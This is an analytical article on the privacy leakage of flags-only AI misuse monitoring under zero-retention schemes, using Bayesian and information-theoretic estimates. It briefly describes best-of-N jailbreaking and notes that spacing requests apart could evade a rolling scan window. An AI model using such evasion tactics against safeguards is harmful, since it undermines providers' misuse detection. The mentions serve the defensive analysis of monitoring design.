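# What Flag Counts, Timing and Categories Reveal in Content-Free AI Monitoring

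## What a flags-only report contains and what it could give away

Content-free monitoring is a way of supervising how an organisation (the customer) uses an AI model. The company that supplies the model (the provider) receives flags, but not the prompts or responses that triggered them. A flag is a record that a safety classifier fired on a request or on a pattern across several requests. Flag metadata is everything about a customer's flags apart from content, such as their number, times and categories.

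Banks, law firms and drug companies often want zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. Providers want to catch misuse that shows only when a person or program looks at many requests together. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP), both meant to satisfy both sides. Under each scheme, the provider's staff get an alert without the conversation behind it. The alert still carries information, because somebody's work produced it at a certain time and on a certain subject.

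### How the text stays behind

A safety classifier is a program that reads a conversation and judges whether it involves some kind of harm. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes Anthropic's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Anthropic can run several at once, each to detect a specific type of harm. A classifier's output can be a few words long however long the conversation is, so the output can be sent elsewhere without the conversation's text.

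In rough outline, the 2026 schemes put the customer's requests and the model's answers in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Software from the provider reads that store automatically. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg, November 2026) reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the scans cover a rolling window of traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the transcripts concerned, and the provider gets a less detailed one. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity,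 according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

In an older, simpler design, the classifier checks each request as it passes and then discards the text. The safeguards for ZDR customers worked this way before EFS, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). A flag on a single request reveals something about one moment and usually one person, while a flag on a pattern may cover several days of activity by several people.

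### The fields of a flag record

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of a single classifier output. It describes a technique in which Claude assesses each conversation after it responds. The assessment states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, and ends with a one-sentence explanation. For EFS, Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* describes the Safety Case, a record that EFS creates for the customer when it detects a risk, which includes harm categories, case status and the IDs of flagged transcripts. It describes Anthropic's own copy only as "monitoring metadata".

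An observer (anyone who sees flag metadata) gets the count by adding up the records, so it is not strictly a field. It is probably the hardest thing to withhold, because a provider that receives each flag as it occurs can always count them. The count gives a baseline rate, the number of flags the customer produces in an ordinary period, which lets an observer notice a burst, a rise above that rate. Days with no flags are also informative, since a break in a regular pattern may mean that some activity has ended or that someone is on holiday.

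A timestamp shows when in the week the activity happened. Flags that cluster between nine and six on weekdays suggest office workers, and the hours also suggest their time zone. Flags at even intervals through the night suggest a script or an AI agent. These patterns are fully visible if the record gives the time of each request. If a periodic scan stamps flags with the time of the scan instead, the request times are uncertain by at least the gap between scans.

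The category names the type of harm that the classifier looks for, and it is the part of the report closest to content. An observer who sees "Biology" learns the field of work, and a finer label, such as one for changes that make a virus spread more easily, would nearly identify the experiment. The severity score can also reveal something about the work, though it is only a number. If the score rises as conversations get closer to dangerous work, a month of low scores followed by a month of high ones suggests that a team has moved from reading about a pathogen to working on it.

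Identifiers link flags to one another. An account identifier shows which customer is involved, and large customers may divide an account further. OpenAI, for example, lets an organisation set data retention separately for each "project" in its account. If a company opened a new API project for a new research programme and its flags carried the project's identifier, whoever received them could tell which flags came from that programme. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* makes user identifiers optional and advises customers to protect them with cryptographic hashing, a one-way scrambling that turns a name or email address into a fixed string of characters. The hash conceals the name, but an observer could still see that the same person set off nine flags out of ten, because the same input always gives the same string. If the customer hashes bare email addresses with a public algorithm, an observer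 with a list of staff addresses can hash each one and look for matches.

Random transcript identifiers reveal little outside the customer's systems, except that two flags with the same identifier come from one conversation. Sequential identifiers would be a mistake, because the gap between two of them shows how many conversations took place in between. Inside the customer's systems, an identifier may also reveal who the user was. The session logs described in Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* link session and message IDs to a verified user, an email address and timestamps, so an intruder with both the flags and these logs could identify the user behind every flag.

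Case status and the written explanation are easy to overlook. Under EFS, Abdullahi writes, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. If the team answers "false positive, legitimate research", the customer has confirmed that the research exists. A one-sentence explanation of why a conversation looked dangerous reveals more, because it summarizes the conversation, and a record that includes one is hard to call content-free.

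### Projects, users and workloads

A hypothetical drug company sends 20,000 requests a day to an AI model and averages 4 biology flags a day, or one per 5,000 requests. It then starts a virology project that adds 12 biology flags a day for 21 days. All of the company's work is lawful. The average rises from 4 flags a day to 16, and over the three weeks the project adds 252 flags to the 84 expected without it.

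The first thing the company might want to keep secret is that the project exists. Drug companies guard the start of a programme because rivals could respond to it and the news could move a share price. In this invented case, the first day of the burst corresponds to the project's start, the last day to its end (or at least the end of the phase that touches on dangerous-looking material), and the height, loosely, to its size.

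A flags-only report can also give away secrets about users, in which case the harm falls on people. If one hashed identifier accounts for most of the invented company's 12 daily flags, one person is evidently at the centre of the project. The timestamps show that person's working hours, late nights and absences. An observer who knows that a certain virologist was at a conference during the second week, when that identifier produced no flags, can make a fair guess at the name.

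Workload secrets concern how the company runs the model, including how many requests it sends, how much of the traffic comes from automated agents, and when a product will launch. Flags reveal these only indirectly. Twelve flags a day would mean about 1,200 requests if the classifier fires on one in a hundred of the project's requests, but about 120 if it fires on one in ten, so an observer needs the firing rate to estimate the volume. The provider is best placed to know that rate because it built the classifier and can run it on its own virology text. Flags in other categories may reveal launch dates. If a software firm has its agents attack its own product before each release, this could produce a burst of cyber flags each time, and an observer would learn the pattern after two or three releases.

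### False alarms that describe real work

In the invented company, all 336 flags are false alarms, because nobody there is misusing anything. Real laboratories should look much the same, for two reasons. The first is that when misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate makes most flags false alarms. Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment by Claude Fable 5 with the verdicts of a stronger classifier. Self-assessment caught 78% of what that classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority cases. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which is low for a classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 conversations in a million are real misuse. A classifier with these rates would catch about 8 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be genuine.

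These figures need some care because Anthropic's own researchers produced them and measured the 78% against another classifier, which can itself be wrong. The 1% covers misuse in general and is a rate per conversation. If the invented company's 20,000 requests were 20,000 separate conversations, 1% would give 200 flags a day, fifty times its baseline of 4. The example therefore assumes a biology classifier that flags a much smaller share of the company's traffic.

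The other reason has to do with the subject. A biology classifier has only the text to go on, and the text of honest vaccine research shares a lot with the text of a plan for a weapon: the names of pathogens, how to grow them, what makes them spread. So its false alarms do not fall evenly over the customer's traffic. The payroll department will hardly ever set one off, and the virologists will do it routinely. One can write the expected number of flags a day as a sum over topics,

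$$\lambda = \sum_t n_t f_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of requests on topic $t$ and $f_t$ the share of them on which the classifier fires. When nobody is misusing the model, every term in the sum is false alarms, and yet $\lambda$ still moves whenever the company shifts people from a topic with a low $f_t$ to one with a high $f_t$. A flag can be wrong as an accusation and accurate as a description. For privacy the second is what counts, and it does not obviously improve as classifiers do. A better classifier would raise fewer false alarms overall, but those that remained would probably come from the work closest to the dangerous kind, which a company may have most reason to keep quiet.

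Customers know that someone has to sort true flags from false ones, and many want to do it themselves. Anthropic reports that firms in regulated industries insisted on using their own reviewers, since rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. This keeps the text of a false alarm inside the company, but the provider still knows the alarm occurred.

### Who sees the flags

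The provider is the assumed observer in these schemes, but other parties also handle the flags, and each interprets them with different background knowledge.

| Observer | What it can see of the flags | What it probably knows already |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The reduced record, for all its customers | Contracts and bills; if it hosts the model, the volume and times of requests |
| An employee of the provider | Whatever internal access rules allow | The same, plus personal contacts and professional interests |
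| Cloud operator | Possibly each flag as it arises, if it runs the scanner | Storage, computing and network use |
| Network eavesdropper | The size and timing of encrypted messages, but no categories | That the company uses the service |
| Court | Any flag records that still exist | Names, dates and documents from the case |
| Intruder | Whatever the breached system stores | Anything from nothing to the staff list |

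Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the EFS safeguards and the entire data flow stays inside its environment. A drug company worried about what Anthropic can learn from its flags should therefore also ask what Amazon or Google can learn from them. A network eavesdropper sees the least, but if a separate message goes out only when a classifier fires, the eavesdropper can still see the burst of traffic, though encryption hides the category.

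The longer flag records are kept, the longer a court could demand them or an intruder could steal them. OpenAI treats classifier outputs as metadata in its abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days by default, or longer if required by law or needed to protect its services or a third party. Its promise to store customer content in a chosen region does not cover "system data", which includes metadata and usage statistics without customer content. The wording suggests that flags are system data but does not settle it. If they are, a European company's flags could be stored in a country whose courts it had hoped to avoid.

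### What the observer already knows

The leak is the difference between what an observer can conclude with the flags and without them. The same 252 extra flags may therefore leak a lot to one observer and almost nothing to another.

If the provider hosts the invented company's model, it already knows from billing that the company sends 20,000 requests a day, and it sees when they arrive, so flags add little to its picture of the workload. They add much more about projects, since a bill looks the same for virology as for marketing copy. If the virologists have moved over from other work, the total volume may not change, and the fourfold rise in biology flags is then the only sign of the project. But if the provider records usage separately for each API project, it would see the new stream of requests without any flags.

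When the model runs on the customer's own machines, by contrast, the provider might know only that it has sold a licence. The flags may be the only data the customer sends out, so any inference about scale, working hours or automation has to come from them. The same record then puts all three kinds of secret at risk. Under EFS and PSP, the customer controls the storage of conversations, but the model runs on a hosted service. Both could still move some way towards the self-hosted case. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing, though it would presumably still count requests in order to charge for them.

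Prior knowledge also includes what the customer has told people. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, after manually reviewing the organisation's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. A provider that has vetted a virology laboratory in this way learns nothing from seeing that the laboratory's work looks like virology. The same goes for a rival who has read the company's job advertisements. If the invented company had announced its virology programme in a press release, its flags could no longer reveal that the programme existed, but they would still show the day work began and whether it was continuing three weeks later.

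## What deployed systems report to AI providers today

EFS and PSP grew out of a dispute about stored text. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its "covered models". These are the Mythos-class models, its most capable, which include Claude Fable 5, and later models of similar ability. The rule applied on every platform that offered these models, so a company with a ZDR agreement generally had to give up ZDR when using them.

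### The 30-day rule

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. A classifier that checks each request alone and then discards it cannot detect the repetition. Anthropic also puts espionage and extortion campaigns in this category, because they can spread over many sessions and accounts.

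By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations, but a flag can let a small group of approved reviewers open the flagged conversation. Anthropic logs each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A customer gains very little from hiding a flag's time or category once the flag lets someone read the text.

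Anthropic expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report quoted by Metz. Regulated firms had practical objections. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a firm which takes on another vendor of this kind has to notify its customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storage would violate privacy rules, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. That probably overstates the law, since the regulation lets a company pass personal data to an outside processor under a suitable contract.

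Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic never explained why it chose 30 days. The company said only that it needs to store data "for a meaningful period of time" to correlate it. A week might work nearly as well, or a month might be too short to catch a patient attacker.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes how a customer can accept retention in one workspace, a division of its Anthropic account, and protect the rest of its text by keeping ZDR in the others. In the chosen workspace, Anthropic keeps inputs, outputs and "other data" for 30 days by default and may access them for safety and security purposes. But if the hypothetical drug company opened a workspace just for its virologists to use Fable, a workspace identifier on their flags would single out the project as surely as a separate API project would.

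### What zero data retention leaves behind

Under Anthropic's older form of ZDR agreement, now called Legacy ZDR, the company does not store prompts or responses after it returns the answer. However, it tells ZDR customers that it "still retains User Safety classifier results" to enforce its usage policy, and it does not state when it deletes them. Anthropic's enforcement included 1.45 million account bans between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

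OpenAI's terms lead to a similar conclusion. Its ZDR setting removes customer content from the abuse monitoring logs, but OpenAI does not list classifier outputs among the data removed, so the logs' usual 30-day limit presumably applies to them. A related setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, treats the logs the same way and differs mainly in what some API features may store. When OpenAI previewed PSP, it described the new signal as similar to the one its existing safety systems send, which also suggests that flags already reached the company under ordinary ZDR.

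Content-free monitoring therefore predates the two 2026 schemes, which extend it to patterns across requests. In the invented example, a provider on ordinary ZDR terms could store all 336 flags from the three-week virology project, and on Anthropic's terms it could keep them for years.

A flag can also allow the provider to keep content it would otherwise not retain. Anthropic says that even under a ZDR arrangement it may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat or session for up to two years. It does not say whether this applies to ZDR under EFS as well as to Legacy ZDR. If a classifier identifies an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review whatever the customer's settings. Under a broader power called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer on particular models, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably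 necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep the content that its classifiers mark as a potential violation, and its staff may read it.

This rule is a problem for a laboratory whose flags are all false alarms, because a fourfold rise in biology flags might make a provider want to investigate, and the investigation could give the provider the text that ZDR had withheld. OpenAI doesn't publish how many flags would lead to this. It would presumably consider their severity and what it knows about the customer first.

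### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026, while Anthropic's customers were still objecting to the 30-day rule. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI gives much the same technical reason as Anthropic had, which is that with more capable models, risks often emerge over time and do not show in a single prompt and response. But OpenAI reached a different conclusion about who should hold the text.

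Under ZDR with PSP, the conversations stay with the customer. OpenAI also offers to store them itself, encrypted with keys its personnel don't have. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it using its own records, while OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether enforcement is necessary.

OpenAI must learn more than the category and severity. Enforcement means acting against an account, so the signal has to identify one, and OpenAI will know when the signal arrived. The account, the arrival time and the number of flags are most of the flag metadata that matters for the drug company's secret, though the signal need not identify users or individual conversations. OpenAI's announcement leaves open whether the account would cover the whole company or one project within it, which would matter a good deal. It also does not list the categories, so it is unclear whether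 a flag on the virology work would read "biology" or something narrower.

Customers can appeal an enforcement decision, or explain that the activity was legitimate, by voluntarily sharing information with OpenAI. An appeal over a false alarm would confirm that the research exists, as would a customer's verdict on a Safety Case, but a company that did not respond might lose access to the model.

The version in which OpenAI stores the conversations is called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off") and has weaker terms. OpenAI can require it by making a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer. It then keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". For one of its API services, OpenAI says that under this policy it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for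 automated safety review. The sample presumably includes requests that no classifier flagged. A company that wants only flags to leave its premises therefore needs ZDR with PSP and its own storage, not just a contract that mentions "Private Safety Processing".

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on PSP for September 2026. The paper exists, since OpenAI now refers customers to its Appendix A for more on Private Retention. A list of categories or a schedule of scans would naturally go in that paper. The gaps described here are in the announcement and the data-controls documentation, so they do not show that OpenAI has kept this information secret.

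Metz reports that OpenAI's private inference had reached an alpha test by November 2026. Even with the text hidden from OpenAI during processing, a safety classifier would still need to read it, most likely inside the same protected environment as the model. If the classifier sent out a flag from there, which it could, private inference would not hide the flag's metadata.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

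Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. Between those dates, it gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which effectively suspended the 30-day rule for them. EFS keeps the 30-day rule but moves the text to the customer's storage. Abdullahi reports that the system promptly deletes temporary copies.

Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review each optional in its September announcement. A customer could in principle take the storage and leave human review by Anthropic switched on. Any statement about what "EFS" sends to Anthropic, including those in the rest of this account, therefore applies only to a customer that has chosen all the protections.

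When EFS detects a risk, it creates a Safety Case that contains no prompts or responses. Security teams can collect it from their cloud storage or through an API, and according to Help Net Security they can also load it into their company-wide system for security alerts. Many more people may have access to that system than to the transcripts. The customer also decides how long to keep records there, so a Safety Case may remain well after the 30 days for which EFS needs the text.

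Anthropic's September account and the November reports seem to disagree about whether Anthropic is notified of flags. In September, Anthropic wrote that flags "go directly to the customer", whose staff would handle them. Help Net Security took this to mean that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags. In November, Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic will also get an alert, which is consistent with Abdullahi's mention of monitoring metadata.

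The accounts are compatible if the September text is about who reviews the conversations. It says that EFS requires no human review by Anthropic employees, but it doesn't say that Anthropic receives nothing. Turow's statement is later and more specific, and it fits the ordinary ZDR terms, which let Anthropic keep classifier results. A customer should assume that Anthropic learns of each detection.

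The contents of Anthropic's copy are harder to establish. The customer's security team reports back on each case, so the two sides presumably need a shared reference for it, and the copy probably includes a case identifier and a time. It may or may not include the harm category. If it included the transcript IDs, Anthropic could count the conversations in each case without being able to open them.

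How EFS groups flags into cases matters just as much. If EFS turned the 252 flags from the invented company's virology project into 252 separate cases, Anthropic would see a burst. If it put them all into one case that stayed open for three weeks and collected transcripts, Anthropic would see a single alert. EFS might also create no case at all, if its software classified the whole pattern as ordinary vaccine research. Neither the September announcement nor the November reports describe the grouping rule. Help Net Security describes EFS as a layer on top of the safeguards that screen single requests, so the older stream of classifier results may well continue, with one record per flag.

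The timing of the scans is uncertain too. Metz's phrase "occasional 15-minute scans" could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes, that it covers 15 minutes of traffic, or that one runs every 15 minutes. The word "occasional" favours the first reading. Anthropic doesn't give the length of its rolling window or the interval between scans. Help Net Security notes that the window's length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests further apart.

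The scan interval matters more for the customer's privacy. Suppose EFS scanned every 15 minutes, sent its alerts immediately, and raised an alert soon after the request that completed a pattern. Anthropic could then time that request to within about 15 minutes, which is precise enough to reveal the virologists' working hours. With one scan a night, it would learn only the day. Either schedule would be precise enough to show a project that lasts 21 days, so the uncertainty about scans affects what the flags reveal about users much more than what they reveal about projects.

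### Claude on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Azure

Who receives the flags also depends on where the customer buys the model. When a customer buys access to Claude through Microsoft Foundry (the service on Microsoft's Azure cloud), Anthropic is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Google is the processor for the Google-managed version. For abuse monitoring, a Foundry customer is therefore subject to Anthropic's terms, while Anthropic refers a Bedrock customer to Amazon's.

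The 30-day rule follows the same division. On Bedrock, the retained text stays inside Amazon's cloud. On Foundry, Anthropic has customers configure retention for each Azure subscription, and a company whose subscription has ZDR must open a separate one to use the covered models. The separate subscription could isolate a project as a separate workspace would. EFS was not yet available on Foundry when the public beta opened.

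Help Net Security reports that for EFS on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the whole data flow in its own environment. This is hard to reconcile with Turow's remark that Anthropic also gets an alert. The alert may not count as part of the data flow, or Bedrock may be an exception where only Amazon gets it. A drug company that chose Bedrock to keep its flags away from Anthropic would need written confirmation of who receives the alerts.

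### What the access logs miss

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that the company offers to some customers. Each time an Anthropic employee views one of a customer's prompts or responses, the customer gets an entry with the time, the employee's department, a reason such as "safety_review", and the message ID, but not the employee's name. If Anthropic decides to keep content for an investigation and the customer holds the encryption keys, Anthropic re-encrypts that content outside the customer's key and records this in the log.

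The Access Transparency log records views of content. Automated scans create no entries. Under the published rules, an Anthropic employee could also chart a customer's biology flags for a year without creating an entry, because looking only at flag metadata does not involve viewing a prompt or response. Anthropic may well have internal controls on this, but the customer could not check them through the log. The log is also unavailable on Bedrock, Foundry and the Google-managed version.

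The entries are themselves a kind of flag metadata. An entry marked "safety_review" shows that a particular message drew the safeguards team's attention on a particular day. Entries can take up to two business days to arrive, so they can't serve as a live signal. But Anthropic retains the feed's data for six years, while the message itself is normally deleted after 30 days. An intruder who got into the feed in 2031 could still see which weeks of 2026 had many such entries.

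### The systems compared

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* starts from the premise that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores the data, how long it keeps them and what it does with them. Both companies now answer these questions fairly fully for prompts and responses, but their answers for flags are patchy.

Neither OpenAI's preview of PSP nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions random noise, dummy flags or a deliberate delay. Without such measures, each company gets an exact count of the alerts its system sends. Both designs give the provider less detail in each alert than the customer gets, but neither description includes anything that would limit what the provider could learn from the number of alerts or their dates.

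The retention terms of both companies also leave open whether a litigant or a government agency could demand the flags alone, although Anthropic publishes information on how it handles legal requests. Courts can generally order a company to produce relevant records that it holds, and the terms contain no exception for classifier results. If the customer controls storage of the text, a court that wants the conversations would probably have to go to the customer, but this does not protect flags that have already reached the provider.

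| | Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Anthropic, EFS | OpenAI, ZDR | OpenAI, ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider receives | Classifier results; fields not listed | An alert and monitoring metadata; fields not listed | A signal of the type of activity | Category and severity; by implication, account and arrival time |
| What the customer receives | Not stated | Safety Case with harm categories, status and transcript IDs | Not stated | The full alert |
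| Timing | Checks on single requests; reporting time not stated | Periodic scans; interval unclear | Checks on single interactions; reporting time not stated | Checks across related interactions; interval not stated |
| How long the provider keeps flags | No period stated | No period stated | Presumably up to 30 days by default, with exceptions | Not stated separately; perhaps as for ZDR |
| Noise or deliberate delay | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
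| Whether a court can demand flags | Not addressed in the retention terms | Not addressed in the announcement | Not addressed in the retention terms | Not addressed in the preview |
| Other open points | Whether results carry a workspace identifier | How flags become cases; whether Anthropic gets alerts from Bedrock | How many flags could lead to Safety Retention | List of categories; whether alerts identify a project |

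## Calculating what a burst of flags tells an observer

Flag counts vary by chance. If the invented drug company produces 4 biology flags one day and 6 the next, an observer learns almost nothing. The observer learns more from a day with 14 flags, and can use basic probability theory to calculate how much that count should change their mind.

### From a count to a belief

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It applies when an event has very many independent chances to happen and a small probability each time. The company's 20,000 daily requests, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a biology flag, fit this description and give an average of 4 flags a day. If the average is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $k$ flags in a day is

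$$P(k \mid \lambda) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

For 14 flags, the formula gives 0.0056% when the average is 4, or about one day in 17,700. When the average is 16, as it is during the virology project, it gives 9.3%. Dividing the larger probability by the smaller gives the likelihood ratio, in which the factorials cancel:

$$\frac{P(14 \mid 16)}{P(14 \mid 4)} = \left(\frac{16}{4}\right)^{14} e^{-(16-4)} \approx 1{,}650.$$

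A day with 14 flags is therefore about 1,650 times as likely with the project as without it. The probability that there is a project also depends on how plausible one was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this likelihood ratio. Suppose the observer starts with a 1% belief that the project is under way, which is reasonable if the company runs one three-week project of this kind about every six years. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 1,650 gives odds of about 16.7 to 1 in favour, or a belief of 94%.

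In this example, each extra flag multiplies the ratio by four. Nine flags would be slight evidence for the project, and eight would be slight evidence against it. A second day with 14 flags would raise the belief above 99.99%. A quiet day with the usual four flags would lower a 1% belief to about 0.002%.

### How far to trust the 94%

The calculation assumes that the observer knows the baseline rate and how many flags a project would add, and that the flags are independent. Real observers would be unsure of all three. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 14 flags and the 1% starting belief. The project still adds 12 flags a day in every row except the second.

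| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 4, independent flags | 1,650 | 94% |
| Project adds 4, 12 or 24 flags a day, each equally likely | 660 | 87% |
| Baseline flags fall only on weekdays, so the weekday baseline is 5.6 | 56 | 36% |
| Baseline is really 8 | 2.3 | 2% |
| Flags always come in pairs | 41 | 29% |
| Flags always come in groups of seven | 2.9 | 3% |

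Not knowing the size of the project affects the result little, but an error in the baseline affects it a lot and is easy to make. An observer who divides a week's flags by seven, when nobody works at weekends, loses most of the 94%. The provider is better protected against this error than other observers are. OpenAI collects usage statistics and billing information, and a provider with such records can divide flags by requests to see whether the company has become busier. It can also check whether flags rose for every customer on the day it updated a classifier. An intruder who has only one customer's flag history can't make either check.

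Flags often occur in clusters rather than independently. A chat application normally resends the earlier messages with each new one, so a single alarming question can trigger a flag on every later turn. If flags always came in groups of seven, 14 flags would be only two events, and two events in one day would not be very surprising.

Real clusters vary in size, so statisticians often model them with the negative binomial distribution, which resembles the Poisson but allows a larger spread. An observer can check past records for clustering by comparing the variance of the daily counts with their average, since the two are equal in a Poisson model. Suppose the variance was 12 around the average of 4, and the project's flags clustered in the same way. Fourteen flags would then occur on about one ordinary day in 175, the likelihood ratio would be about 6, and the belief would rise only to 6%.

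Counts from more days can make up for clustering, at least when different days are independent. Under the same negative binomial model, three successive days with 16 flags would bring the belief back to 93%, and the company's project lasts 21 days. More days would not correct a wrong baseline, however. If a classifier update had quadrupled the company's ordinary flags, each further day would make the observer more certain of a mistaken conclusion. One day's count justifies less confidence than 94%, but three weeks of such counts would be very strong evidence that something has changed.

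### Times and categories

The observer can apply the same reasoning to the time of a flag by asking how likely that time would be under each explanation. Suppose the company has laboratories in London and Singapore, and the observer wants to know which one runs the project. In winter, 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. in London is 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Singapore. If half of a Singapore team's flags fell in those hours but only 2% of a London team's did, each flag in those hours would multiply the odds that Singapore runs the project by 25. Two such flags might be enough to identify the laboratory, unless one person working late in London caused both.

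Over several months, clock changes and holidays can help an observer distinguish places that share a time zone. London and Reykjavik keep the same time in winter, but only London moves its clocks forward in spring, so its office hours then start an hour earlier in universal time. A drop in flags on a national holiday is evidence of which country they come from. This can work with only a few flags a day if the observer collects them for long enough.

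It is hard to tell from flags whether a person or a script is sending the requests. A script may send a request exactly every ten minutes, but if the classifier flags one request in fifty, more or less at random, the gaps between flags are irregular and average over eight hours. The only remaining sign of the schedule is that every gap is a multiple of ten minutes. An observer with exact timestamps could notice this after a handful of flags. An observer who received only the times of periodic scans probably could not, and would have to rely on cruder signs such as steady activity through nights and weekends. Those signs are ambiguous, since a scientist may leave a long job running overnight.

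Categories change the calculation by changing the baseline. Biology flags are normal for a drug company, so the observer needed 14 of them. Suppose instead that the provider's label covered only changes that make a virus spread more easily, that the company normally produced one such flag every ten days, and that the project added three a day. A day with three flags would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1,480 and would raise the 1% belief to 94%, so three narrow flags would be about as strong evidence as 14 broad ones. But the observer needs to know the narrow baseline, and rare events take a long time to count. If the baseline were actually three flags every ten days, the belief would reach only 40%.

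A category can also reveal that a customer may have had a break-in, perhaps before it has told its own clients or shareholders. An alert for stolen credentials, one of the types Anthropic lists for EFS, would suggest this.

### Linking flags to public facts

An observer can date a project well from its flags but can learn little from them about what the project involves. Public records tend to describe a project better than they date it. A job advertisement may name the virus family recruits will study, a patent application describes the invention, and a trial register entry names the sponsor, the disease and the treatment.

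An observer can learn some of these facts before the flags appear, which raises the starting belief. If the drug company had advertised for virologists, the observer might start at 10% rather than 1%. Fourteen flags would then raise the belief to 99.5%. The starting belief makes a larger difference on a day with 10 flags, which would raise a 1% belief to 6% and a 10% belief to 42%.

Other facts that help explain a burst become public later. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, and sponsors often register a clinical trial years after the laboratory work that led to it. A burst that was unexplained in 2026 could therefore become easy to explain in 2028, if somebody still had the flag records. The observer would also learn when the work began and how long the company took to file, which the patent leaves out. This is one reason it matters how long providers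 keep classifier results.

Linking bursts to public facts in this way can easily make an observer overconfident. An expanding company hires more people, files more patents and sends more requests, so a job advertisement and a burst may both result from growth. An observer who treats them as independent evidence counts that growth twice. Anyone who searches long enough will also find a public fact to match almost any burst. Experiments on other kinds of metadata give a better idea than the arithmetic does of how often such guesses succeed.

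### Measuring a leak in bits

Bayes' rule shows what one observer should conclude from one day's flags. Comparing two report designs is easier with a single figure for how much each would leak on average. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, describes the usual measure, mutual information, and argues for min-entropy leakage instead.

Mutual information starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a near-certainty has an entropy close to zero. If $X$ is the secret and $Y$ is what the observer sees, the mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty:

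$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y), \qquad H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

Min-entropy leakage starts from the chance that the observer's best single guess is right, which Smith calls vulnerability. Before the observation it is $V(X) = \max_x P(x)$. Afterwards, on average, it is

$$V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y \max_x P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

and the leakage is $\log_2 \big(V(X \mid Y)/V(X)\big)$, so one bit means that the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

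Suppose the provider receives only one word a day about the invented company, "burst" if there were 9 or more biology flags and "normal" otherwise. In the Poisson model, "burst" appears on 2.1% of ordinary days and 97.8% of project days. An observer who thinks the project is as likely as not starts with one bit of uncertainty and a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The daily word raises that chance to 97.8%. The min-entropy leakage is 0.97 bits and the mutual information is 0.85 bits.

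Now suppose the observer starts with a 1% belief that there is a project, as before. The initial uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, and the report removes 0.05 of them. The min-entropy leakage is exactly zero, because "no project" remains the better guess even after a "burst" raises the belief from 1% to 32%. The observer guesses "no project" every day and is right 99% of the time, with or without the report. The rise to 32% could still be useful to a rival who would profit from acting on a one-in-three chance that the company had started a virology project.

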